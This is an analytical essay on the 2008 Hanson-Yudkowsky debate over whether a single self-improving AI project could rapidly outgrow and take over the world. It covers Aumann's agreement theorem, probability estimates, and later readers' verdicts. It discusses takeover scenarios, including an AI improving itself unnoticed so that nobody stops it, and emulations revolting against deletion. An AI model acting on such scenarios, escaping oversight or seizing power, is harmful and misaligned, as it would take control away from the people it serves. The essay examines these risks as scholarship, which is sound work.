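| 30 November | Yudkowsky | What would you do if one project could win everything? | That he would fight; when pressed, that he might join Yudkowsky's coalition |
| 4 December | Yudkowsky | What makes a model "vetted"? | That it is a matter of degree, with no sharp line |

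Hanson usually replied in the same thread in a few sentences, and some of these replies were too short to be useful. Yudkowsky gave his best answers in whole posts, days or months after the question.

Yudkowsky's reply on Engelbart was his best. On 20 November he had called the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He then read the opening of Engelbart's 1962 proposal and wrote that he could now see where Hanson was coming from, because Engelbart had thought of computers as a way to make people smarter. He described the plan fairly before arguing that it could not have taken off, and admitted he was reading a great deal into a single paper. If he had treated Hanson's question about sharing the same way in November, the debate might have been half as long.

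### Giving ground

Both men conceded points readily, though most of the concessions were minor. After the misunderstanding over "unfriendly", Yudkowsky agreed with every item on Hanson's list of things that make one competitor outdo the rest, and suggested about eight more. Hanson added many of them. On 24 November, Yudkowsky wrote that economists didn't ask where discoveries come from, and invited correction. Hanson and a reader called Jon pointed him to the literature, and he replied, "I retract my words. Reading now." Ten days later he was arguing in detail about a theory from that literature.

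Yudkowsky was also generous about method. When Hanson derived predictions about the fossil record from his theory, Yudkowsky called it "a virtuous step to try", although he thought the predictions were wrong. On 1 December, after writing that human knowledge grows exponentially, he added an unprompted postscript saying that he had repeated the idea out of habit and wasn't sure it made sense.

None of this concerned the main conclusions. The admissions that did were Yudkowsky's to the former Intel employee and Hanson's about observers before the rise of humans. Neither man then gave a new probability in the printed exchange.

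Yudkowsky was clearer about what would change his mind than he usually gets credit for. On 21 November he wrote that he might have to discard his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal theory that fitted the data and made concepts such as "optimization efficiency" unnecessary. On 3 December he listed the kinds of AI development that his view ruled out. But nobody could observe any of these until someone had built a powerful AI, so the list did not help a reader trying to decide in 2008.

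Hanson's list of 16 November was more useful for that purpose, although he hadn't written it to say what would change his mind. He expected a leader to get further ahead if a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, if little information leaks out, and if competitors share few standards and parts. Evidence about AI research on each of these points already existed. Showing that AI was an extreme case on most of them would have given Hanson reason, on his own principles, to take the possibility of a single winner much more seriously.

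### The closing posts

On 7 December, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson reduced the list to one question. He separated a mind's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the many separate things it has learned. If AIs get better mainly by collecting content, which developers can share and sell, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. One project could break away only through a long series of powerful ideas about architecture, each of which made the system just good enough to find the next. Twenty ideas that each doubled the system's power would make it about a million times as powerful, which Hanson thought was still far too little.

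Hanson asked what evidence there was that so many powerful ideas could be found close together, and whether natural selection had ever found such a series. He also asked what Yudkowsky knew that other people didn't, and why he couldn't tell them.

Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson said more bluntly that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but he didn't think there was much there. He still couldn't follow how comparing chimpanzee and human brains led to the claim that better minds are easy to find. He also saw no reason to accept the origin of life and the origin of human minds as the right cases to compare with AI.

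Yudkowsky replied on 11 December with "What I Think, If Not Why". He disliked listing his positions without defending them, but he thought they could discuss his reasons only once Hanson had the positions straight. So in his view, three weeks of argument had not got past the first of the six tests. One position was that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture is mostly about deep insight. He acknowledged that he had hardly addressed this on the blog. His example of such an insight was Bayes nets, diagrams of causes and effects that let a program reason with probabilities.

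The two men had found the premise that divided them, and they agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet argued for it. Hanson deserves most of the credit for finding it, because he kept asking what would stop improvements from spreading until they had narrowed the answer to architecture. Yudkowsky deserves some for admitting the gap. But he was proposing that a single project would take over the world, and a reader who had followed every post since June still had only a sketch of why there would be just one.

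Hanson left a question open too. He never said why the easy improvements should run out at about the human level. That hurt his case less, because he was arguing that foom was unlikely and did not need to know exactly what would prevent it.

### A critic who shared most of the premises

Hanson was an unusually easy critic for Yudkowsky to engage with. They shared a blog, had met at Oxford to talk about the same subject, and agreed on seven points that Hanson had listed. A typical AI researcher of 2008 would have questioned whether there was anything to discuss, but Yudkowsky did not have to persuade Hanson that there was.

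Yudkowsky did mention AI researchers in passing, and his tone was much harsher than when he discussed Engelbart. He wrote that Lenat had been "wasting his life" on Cyc, and wondered whether something besides foolishness could explain it. He called two other people's projects even sillier, and told Hanson that the projects of "meddling dabblers" would destroy the world. These people weren't there to answer, so the remarks can't show how he would have argued with them, but they make it risky to assume that he would have read their papers as patiently as he read Engelbart's.

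Hanson was harder on Shulman than on Yudkowsky. On 22 November he thought Shulman was claiming that a country with a lead in emulations would obviously want to kill everybody else. He called the comments "crazy paranoid rants" and asked if any social scientist found them remotely plausible. The economist James Miller, another guest writer, answered that he did. Shulman explained that he had been replying to Hanson's claim that self-interest would restrain the powerful, and that he expected most such groups just to disarm their rivals. When Hanson blamed another disagreement on "basic economic confusion", Shulman replied that he knew the relevant results very well.

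Two days after the outburst, Hanson thanked Shulman for engaging thoughtfully with his scenario. He quoted Shulman's objection that emulations facing deletion would revolt, and suggested six ways to prevent a revolt, including hardware that could track and disable rented bodies and training only copies with no history of rebellion. This was a proper answer to a hard question, but Shulman had needed two long posts and many comments to get it. Yudkowsky, who shared the blog with Hanson, could usually get a reply to a single line.

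## Whether continued disagreement shows that someone reasoned badly

Hanson and Yudkowsky stopped in mid-December about as far apart as they had started. Both believed, however, that honest, rational people who know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing about facts. Yudkowsky wrote on 6 December that they shared this belief, and that such a disagreement should not occur "unless something is very wrong". Cowen and Hanson had gone further in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), arguing that most lasting disagreements are dishonest. They thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the paper.

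### Aumann's theorem

The belief rests on a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person starts with before seeing any evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability that person gives to something afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The theorem has three conditions:

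- Both people start from the same prior.
- Both are Bayesians, which means they revise their probabilities by the rules of probability as they learn things.
- Their estimates are *common knowledge*. Both know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

They do not need to have the same evidence, or to tell each other what it is.

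One of Aumann's examples can be restated with cards. Someone draws a card from four, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. The card is the 1, so Ann says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3.

Each could have worked out the other's figure without hearing it, and they would still have disagreed. But Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his figure. For all he knows, the card is the 3. Ann would then think it might be the 4, in which case Ben would be certain.

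Ann and Ben reach agreement by announcing their probabilities, without either of them describing any evidence. Ben announces 1/3, so Ann learns that the card is not the 4. If she had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3 and lower her probability to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge. Ann gives the same estimate in every one of them, so the event's overall probability within that set must equal her estimate. By the same reasoning it must equal Ben's, so the two estimates are the same. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial". He also noticed that people respect each other and still "disagree heartily", and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

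### Why Cowen and Hanson called disagreement dishonest

Nobody meets Aumann's conditions exactly. Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen argued that this matters less than it seems. In their example, John and Mary both glimpse a car speeding away. He thinks it was an old tan Ford, and she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no reason to trust her glimpse more just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her glimpse more weight.

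Cowen and Hanson reviewed results showing that much the same conclusion holds under weaker conditions. People can be fairly confident, rather than certain, of each other's honesty. They can have many irrational habits, provided that some part of the mind corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive corrects for unreliable staff. They don't need exact figures, as long as both are openly aware that one person's estimate is at least as high as the other's.

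That last result applies to Hanson and Yudkowsky even though Yudkowsky never gave a number, so that his estimate could hardly be common knowledge. Both men knew, and knew that the other knew, that Yudkowsky thought foom more likely than Hanson did. Two Bayesians with a common prior could not be in that position. Hanson and Yudkowsky could still have been talking about somewhat different events, since Hanson's figure was for a sudden rise without warning and Yudkowsky later allowed two years. This might account for some of the disagreement, but Hanson did not find the two-year version convincing either.

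Cowen and Hanson thought the usual cause of disagreement was that people start out assuming they reason better than others. They cited a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. They called this "dishonest" because people criticize the assumption in others while making it themselves. People usually do this without noticing, so the word does not imply lying.

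Cowen and Hanson also tried to estimate how many people avoid the fault. If one person in ten thousand avoided it, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, there should be about a thousand pairs who no longer had self-serving disagreements with each other. They knew of none, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. Academics who accepted the theory went on disagreeing, even with one another.

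### Where different priors come from

The theorem assumes that people start from the same priors, but many economists see nothing wrong with having different ones. Morris (1995) asked why his profession accepted that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to show that such differences are hard to defend. He imagined two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, because they have different priors. He then asked what each would have believed before knowing which prior he would get, and called this earlier belief a *pre-prior*. To be consistent, a person's prior must match his pre-prior once he learns who received which prior:

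q<sub>1</sub>(E | p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>) = p<sub>1</sub>(E)

Here q<sub>1</sub> is the first astronomer's pre-prior, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two priors, and E is any claim about the universe. If he accepts that nature might just as easily have swapped the two priors, whatever the size of the universe, he can't consistently keep a prior that differs from his colleague's. To keep it, he has to believe that he would have leaned toward a finite universe only if a finite universe really was more likely, and that his colleague's prior correlates with the truth only to the extent that it correlates with his own. But genetic inheritance doesn't depend on the truth in this way. For example, a woman who inherits a gene for optimism that her brother lacks has no reason to think she got it because things will turn out well.

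This makes the impasse more awkward for Hanson than for Yudkowsky, because Hanson had published an argument against using different starting points to excuse a disagreement. But that argument applies better to differences caused by genes than to differences caused by careers. Hanson's years among economists and Yudkowsky's years of thinking about AI gave them different information and skills, and Hanson's formula treats information separately from priors. Someone who has studied growth may be better at forecasting it, but the formula can't show whose training suited the question better.

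The argument also lacked the kind of testing Hanson wanted for Yudkowsky's ideas. Hanson recalls in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that the paper was rejected eight times before it was published.

### Whether they simply ran out of time

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates. He shows that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to have a chance of at least 1 − δ of ending up within ε of each other, however much each of them knows. This surprised him, as he had expected agreement to take so long that two busy people might fail to reach it.

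Two people need to exchange at most 1,000 messages to have a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points of each other. Hanson and Yudkowsky already agreed by that measure before the debate began, since chances of 1% and 10% are nine points apart. Coming within one point with the same probability takes at most 100,000 messages. A real pair might need far fewer in either case.

The calculations needed to reach agreement are much harder than the conversation. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect Bayesians, but the work grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion in the ten-point case. He admitted that this was impractical, though he expected improvements. He still concluded that complexity was not the main obstacle to agreement, because the amount of computation does not depend on how much the two people know. This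 is persuasive for idealized agents but less so for two men writing blog posts in their spare time.

Hanson and Yudkowsky never tried anything like Aaronson's procedure, in which people take turns announcing estimates. Instead, they argued about reasons for three weeks.

Their conversation also fails a test that Aaronson took from Hanson's work. If Bob puts the chance of something at 5% and Alice answers 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she should not be able to predict that it will be lower than hers. By this rule, if Yudkowsky had announced 10%, he should have expected Hanson's next figure to average 10%, but nobody who had followed the posts would have predicted that.

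Aaronson eventually attributed persistent disagreement to people not sharing a common prior. He wrote that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over possible religions, because their priors are still forming. He answered Hanson's argument about origins by pointing to the "tremendous gap" between understanding another person's perspective and adopting it. But he did not think every prior was equally rational, so a reader who agrees with him still has to decide which prior makes more sense for AI.

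### How the two men explained it

In "Is That Your True Rejection?", on 6 December, Yudkowsky argued that people often reject an idea on sight and find a reason afterwards. Some people told him they would take him seriously if he had a doctorate, but he doubted it. He gave the example of Eric Drexler, who had proposed molecular nanotechnology, then spent six years working out the technical details and earned a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics who had asked for this did not change their minds. He suspected that when two rational people can't settle a disagreement quickly, its real source is hard to explain or admit. It might be an intuition, a professional outlook, or a fear of having been wrong.

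Hanson replied that a disagreement need not rest on one true objection, because many factors can combine into an estimate. This was a good answer, and it helps explain why his view changed so little. Someone who doubts a claim for five separate reasons will still doubt it after hearing a reply to one of them.

Two days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky applied the idea to the two of them. He asked whether Hanson really rejected all untested abstractions or demanded more of Yudkowsky's because he disliked where they led. Yudkowsky's own sticking point was that Hanson's models seemed full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less. He could not make himself believe in a future where nobody opened the boxes and redesigned the minds inside. He acknowledged that Hanson could equally suspect him of being emotionally unwilling to accept that future.

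Hanson answered with a list of corrections, noting for example that he had written about communities of faster emulations. He also pointed out that any model useful for forecasting world trends has to leave out detail about minds. He added that specialists in growth, unlike most readers, could judge which model was better tested.

This led them to consider asking someone else, the most promising idea in the exchange. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, the economist who had written a guest post. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already heard Hanson's side. He said he avoided citing one researcher who agreed with him, because they had talked too much for the man to be unbiased. Hanson said that Jones had read and liked his growth paper but that they had never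 discussed Yudkowsky's concepts, and offered to email his reply. Yudkowsky accepted. The thread in Hanson and Yudkowsky ends there, with no verdict from Jones.

In November, Hanson thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they relied on different abstractions and differed in how far they trusted their personal analysis. On 7 December he was less charitable, and remarked that Yudkowsky's scenario was "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", since it made people with deep insights more valuable than ever before. This is the charge of self-favoring belief from his paper with Cowen. It was fair to raise, but it also applies to Hanson, an economist whose own scenario is one that economists are best placed to forecast.

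Yudkowsky's last attempt, "The Mechanics of Disagreement" on 10 December, shows how a disagreement can survive when both people follow the rules. A man thinks there is an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads, so his evidence favors heads by 4 to 1. He tells a second person, who replies "25%", or odds of 1 to 3. If that reply fully accounts for the man's evidence, the second person must have independent evidence favoring tails by 12 to 1, and the man should accept the 25%.

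But suppose the second person trusts him less and counts his evidence as only 2 to 1. The same reply then implies evidence of 6 to 1 for tails. If he is sure that his evidence was worth 4 to 1, his final odds are 4 to 6, or 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, the result of multiplying 4 to 1 by the reply's own odds of 1 to 3, which looks like a slip.) They are now fifteen percentage points apart, only because they disagree about how reliable he is.

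Yudkowsky allowed three excuses for continuing to disagree with someone: his arguments are clearly wrong, he clearly hasn't taken in yours, or he clearly trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson argued that if you knew your opponent kept disagreeing only when one of these excuses clearly applied, his disagreement would be evidence against you, and you ought to back down. Two people can therefore both keep using the excuses only if neither trusts the other to use them carefully.

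### What the size of the gap shows

Odds are a better measure of the gap between 1% and 10% than percentage points, which make it look trivial. The odds differ by a factor of 11, or about 3.5 bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

| Hanson's chance | Yudkowsky's chance | Ratio of their odds | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 111 | 6.8 |

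Both of Hanson's figures were limits, so 3.5 bits is the minimum, and the other rows show how quickly it grows.

Even so, 3.5 bits is not much. Seeing a coin land heads three times in a row gives three bits of evidence that it has two heads, and a fourth head brings the total to four. Small differences of judgment can add up to that. If foom requires four things to go a certain way, a person who gives each a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 10%. A person who gives each a 32% chance ends up at about 1%. Neither person's estimate would seem unreasonable on any single step.

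An observer can therefore conclude that the two men were not ideal Bayesians with a common prior, and that each probably trusted his own reasoning more than the other man trusted it. This is true of nearly everyone, so the observer learns little about these two in particular. If, for example, careful reasoners fail to agree on questions like this 95% of the time and careless ones 99% of the time, seeing a pair fail to agree raises the odds that they were careless by only about 4%.

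The failure to agree also doesn't show which of them was at fault. It would have looked much the same whichever man had been too stubborn. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about each man separately. Cowen and Hanson listed some possible signs of self-deception, including self-interest, strong emotion, informal analysis and an inability to put supporting arguments into words. Both men had something at stake. The last sign counts against Yudkowsky, who wrote on 8 December that he had worn himself out on a walk asking why he believed that AI depends mostly on large insights. Hanson took the paragraphs that followed as the answer, and compared himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky replied that those paragraphs had nothing to do with the question, and he gave no other answer in the thread.

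This deserves only limited weight. Yudkowsky's admission of the search was more candid than anything Hanson wrote about his own motives in reply to these posts, and Cowen and Hanson warned that people pick whichever signs favor their own side. But Yudkowsky's case for a single winner depended on large insights, so the admission gave an observer reason to trust him less on that point than on feedback or hardware, where he had at least set out his reasons.

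The outcome would not necessarily settle who had judged better, either. If Hanson gave a foom a 1% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 10%, a foom would favor Yudkowsky's estimate by 10 to 1. If no foom ever came, that would favor Hanson's estimate by only 1.1 to 1, because he would have given that outcome 99% and Yudkowsky 90%.

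## Which side an informed observer should have favored at the end of 2008

A careful reader in December 2008 should have agreed with Hanson on the main question, that one AI project probably would not outgrow the rest of the world. But she had no good reason to be as sure as he was. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI below 1%, while a few percent fits the evidence of the time better.

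### What the observer had to go on

An informed observer at the end of 2008 could read the posts and comment threads, Hanson's papers, and other economists' work on growth. She knew that Eurisko had stalled, that Cyc had not become the general intelligence Lenat wanted, and that no program came close to general human ability. She could also look up expert opinion on when machines would match people, though most of it was poor evidence.

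The nearest thing to a survey of AI researchers was an informal poll at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006. The conference celebrated the 1956 summer project that launched the field, and assessed the field's progress and prospects (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", 41% of respondents answered more than fifty years and another 41% answered never (AI Impacts, 2014, *AI@50 Survey*). At most 18% therefore expected it within fifty years. A newspaper report on the conference, *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), also described a sense that developers still had far to go.

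Nobody knows how many people answered the poll, and many of them were probably students. The question was also odd because it echoed the 1956 proposal's conjecture, quoted by Moor, that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Some respondents may have thought that this included consciousness. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a machine that can do AI research, and a machine could do that long before it could simulate every aspect of a person.

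A second survey, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), collected guesses about the likelihood of disasters before 2100 from participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008. The median guess for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for molecular nanotechnology weapons and higher than for any other cause listed. The median for a billion deaths from AI was also 5%, so respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are more likely than most people to worry about them, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

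Published opinion ranged from scorn to excitement. Hanson's June 2008 magazine article appeared in a special report that opened with IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, which compared believers in the singularity to everyone in history who has longed to escape death. In the same issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". He criticized the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Yudkowsky had stopped doing this years before, so the criticism applies better to Hanson's growth curves than to foom.

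On 25 October, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Jose. One attendee concluded in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that nobody could dismiss the idea of a singularity any longer, though he called whether it would happen "a slightly different question". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (2010) recalls saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

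All this evidence is about whether and when advanced AI would come, or how dangerous it might be. None of the surveys included a question about whether one machine would overtake everyone else in a few weeks, so an observer who wanted to defer to experts on foom had no survey of their opinions to use.

### Six claims

The debate combined several questions, and a reader could side with different men on different ones.

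| Claim | Who held it | The evidence in December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters enough to study now | Both | Strongly for |
| Self-improvement could speed progress sharply | Yudkowsky; Hanson doubted the speed he proposed | Moderately for, with the size of the speedup unknown |
| One project would pull away from the world | Yudkowsky | Fairly strongly against |
| Brain emulation will come before hand-coded AI | Hanson | About even |
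| A few deep insights are enough | Yudkowsky | Moderately against |
| Safety work is worth doing | Both | Strongly for |

**Studying AI now.** A one-in-five chance that machine intelligence would greatly change the world within a working lifetime was plenty of reason for a few people to start studying it. The Dartmouth poll left room for nearly that chance of success within fifty years. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and neither thought the world would look much the same afterward. The poll also gives the best reason to wait, because early work may concern the wrong kind of machine if most of the field expects to need more than fifty years or never to succeed.

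Hanson's best objection to a sharp speedup concerned the size of the jump. His figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week means some sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours, and neither economics nor AI had produced anything like it. Yudkowsky's own figure was two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, or about seven to twenty doublings. If these took the two years he was willing to allow, the AI's ability would double every five to sixteen weeks.

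Hanson expected the world economy to double every week to month, so the slower version of foom could be no faster than his own forecast, at least up to nanotechnology. The comparison is rough, because an AI's ability and the world's output are different things. Still, it shows that an observer could accept a sharp speedup whichever man she believed. Her only evidence for a speedup within weeks was Yudkowsky's general argument about feedback.

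**One project pulling away.** Yudkowsky fairly pointed out that AI projects in 2008 shared very little, and that there were few standard stores of processed knowledge a team could buy and plug into its own program. Hanson answered that almost every technology begins with many incompatible designs. He argued that people settle on a few of them once they start using the technology seriously, and that anyone who sticks with an odd one falls behind.

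Hanson's pattern covers many more cases, so it deserves more weight. But it describes industries with customers, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive machine to be the first working prototype, built before there was much of an industry. An observer had to guess how much useful AI people would be selling by then. If AI earned money well before it could do its own research, as most technologies earn money before they are perfect, there would be time for Hanson's pattern to apply.

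Hanson expected emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI. He dated emulation by projecting trends and hand-coded AI by the opinion of older researchers, which isn't a fair comparison. Those researchers had seen fifty years of failed promises, while emulation had no such history because hardly anyone had tried it. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and by 2008 nobody had turned it into a working copy of the worm's mind. But emulation doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, and Yudkowsky himself thought the field was very far from understanding it. These considerations roughly cancel out.

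In the comments on "What Core Argument?", Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could get well past the human level just by correcting them. He pointed to the time scientists spend on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and estimated that removing this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

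Hanson's reply is correct, but the estimate would matter even if it were ten times too high. It suggests how much room there is above human ability, but not how many separate discoveries lie between a human-level machine and that limit. Yudkowsky had asked Hanson to separate these questions and consider first whether compact insights exist, and only then whether anyone would find them soon. An observer who did so could agree with Yudkowsky that such insights exist and still see little in the record of AI research to suggest that anyone would find them soon.

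**Safety work.** Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on this one too, although they wanted different kinds of work.

### The case for Hanson

Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that the new theory was right. Suppose an observer starts by giving a claim of this kind a chance of one in a thousand, since people often announce that some invention will change everything and are nearly always wrong. To get to 10%, she needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 111. That is about seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees and his arguments about idle hardware, processor speed and feedback are good reasons to take foom seriously, but it is hard to get a factor of 111 out of them, especially since none of them bears much on whether other projects would keep up.

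The history of innovation also supported Hanson's position. He points out in Hanson and Yudkowsky that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, usually from a large community of builders and users. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly become powerful, but not of one that had done so by improving its own tools.

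Hanson's appeal to expert opinion was weaker. He wrote that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's scenario was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists and other specialists would estimate. This was probably true, but he cited no survey. Yudkowsky had written in November that "numerous other AI researchers" believed something similar to foom, but he gave no count either. Specialists can also reject an idea without having examined it, and in 2008 few growth economists had studied minds that redesign themselves. Their silence should lower the observer's estimate of foom's probability a little, but not by a factor of ten.

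### The case for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had found a real difference between AI and everything before it, which was that AI has no protected level. Hanson never showed that this difference wouldn't matter. He argued only that many factors affect growth and that one more would probably not change the outcome.

The historical record also supports much less certainty than Hanson had. In two of the four past upheavals he discussed, the winners took nearly everything. He wrote in November that our form of life seemed to have wiped out every trace of any other, and the first humans displaced their nearest competitors almost completely. The gains from farming and industry spread much more widely.

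Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With two successes in four cases, it gives the next winner a 50% chance of taking nearly everything. An observer who considers only farming and industry, because they are the most recent, gets 25%, which is still far above 1%.

Hanson could object that the winners in these cases were whole lineages or regions, not single teams. If the observer counts teams, there have been millions and none has taken over the world, so the rate is practically zero. In 2012 Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each player can always find another set of cases. To get past this, the observer has to ask why winners used to take more. Hanson thought it was mainly because information had come to leak more easily between competitors. That is a good explanation, but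 it makes the forecast depend on whether AI designs would leak like industrial methods or stay put like genes, which the observer couldn't determine from the historical record.

Hanson's formal model couldn't settle the question either. It included no separate projects and no machine smarter than any existing human, so it could not test Yudkowsky's scenario.

The observer can combine these judgments into a rough estimate. Assuming that machine intelligence arrives at all, she might give a 50% chance that hand-coding comes first, a 50% chance that such an AI then improves itself explosively, a 20% chance that one project keeps the gains, and a 60% chance that nobody outside notices in time to stop it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so she can multiply them to get 3%. If she changes the chance that one project keeps the gains to 10%, the total falls to 1.5%,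 and if she changes it to 40%, the total rises to 6%. Other people would choose other numbers. But to get below Hanson's 1% with the rest unchanged, she would have to put the chance that one project keeps the gains below 7%, and his arguments, though good reasons for a low number, don't justify one that low.

### What readers up to 2013 thought

Most published verdicts came after the book appeared in 2013, so these readers had a few more years of evidence than the observer.

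The statistician Olle Häggström wrote that he didn't know who was right and that both men might be badly wrong, but through most of the book he was "somewhat more convinced" by Yudkowsky. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, he explained that Hanson prefers to extend past trends while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms. He thought Hanson had too few past transitions and too little explanation of why their pattern should continue. Häggström knew Hanson's work well, having read a private draft of a book about emulations, and he ranked both men among the most important thinkers of the time.

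Häggström also had doubts about Yudkowsky. The dialogue in which a skeptic fails to foresee humans reminded him of cranks who argue that people laughed at Galileo too. He was not sure Yudkowsky had answered the point about Engelbart. Suppose word processing covers 2% of the work of research and an AI's thinking covers 90%. Häggström asked whether the feedback from the AI's thinking wouldn't die out as well, once everything else became the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if 90% of a job becomes infinitely fast and the other 10% doesn't change, the whole job gets only ten times faster. To do better, the AI has to speed up the remaining tenth too, including the building and the experiments. Häggström thought it might, but he wondered why the same argument wouldn't work for word processors.

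Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, sided with Hanson, writing on Econlib (2013) that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and from many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan observed that people with high IQs don't keep getting smarter, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

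Several of his readers pointed out that people can't edit their own brains, but programmers can already edit software. One added that a process can go far beyond the human level before it levels off. Both replies are sound. Caplan's first argument describes the limit that Yudkowsky expected AI to remove, so his support should hardly have moved an observer toward Hanson. It does show how much more Hanson had conceded to Yudkowsky than an ordinary skeptical economist would.

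Kaj Sotala, who wrote the summary printed in the book, gave no verdict but added a few comments. He thought Yudkowsky's idea of optimization needed a more rigorous statement, because someone could argue that stars and galaxies also develop through a kind of cumulative search. He also mentioned a paper in which J. Storrs Hall argued that very fast AIs would at some point be able to trade only with one another and would leave humanity far behind, a distributed takeoff that still went badly for people. Häggström called the summary fair but thought it added very little.

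Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street in 2011, on a motion weaker than foom because it didn't require one project to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky's support in the audience fell by thirteen votes, to 32, and Hanson's by seven, to 33. When the moderator announced that many more people were now undecided, Hanson told them, "Good. You should be undecided." The moderator called the count highly unscientific. If the change came from twenty people giving up their earlier opinions, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in four.

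Hanson explained his win by saying that contrarians usually do well in such debates, but this fits his earlier debate with Caplan better. He started that one behind by 42 votes to 10 and finished behind by 25 to 20, whereas he started only slightly behind Yudkowsky. The vote at Jane Street is therefore weak evidence about the arguments and even weaker evidence about AI, since most of the change was toward having no opinion.

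### Averaging the two probabilities

An observer who couldn't choose between the two men might have averaged their estimates. The plain average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. Another way is to convert the chances to odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

The plain average suits an observer who thinks one of the men has the right number but can't tell which, while the geometric mean suits one who thinks each is partly right and the answer lies between their numbers. The methods also respond differently to extreme estimates, which matters here because Hanson gave an upper limit for his own estimate and a lower limit for Yudkowsky's.

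| Hanson's chance | Yudkowsky's chance | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |

The plain average depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to Yudkowsky, who never gave one himself. If Hanson were ten times as doubtful, the average would hardly change. The geometric mean gives both men's doubts equal weight, so it is the better choice for an observer with no reason to trust one much more than the other. It is also close to the 3% estimate built from the separate claims, though partly by luck.

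Neither figure reflects the arguments. Averaging opinions makes sense for someone who can't judge the reasons behind them, but the observer had hundreds of pages of arguments to evaluate.

### How much conduct should count

For the same reason, good or bad conduct should have changed her view only slightly. Where Yudkowsky set out an argument in full, as he did on feedback, she could check it herself, and his manners didn't affect whether it was right. Conduct was relevant where she had to take someone's word for a claim. The main example is Yudkowsky's belief that AI depends mostly on deep insights, which he had hardly defended despite weeks of requests from Hanson.

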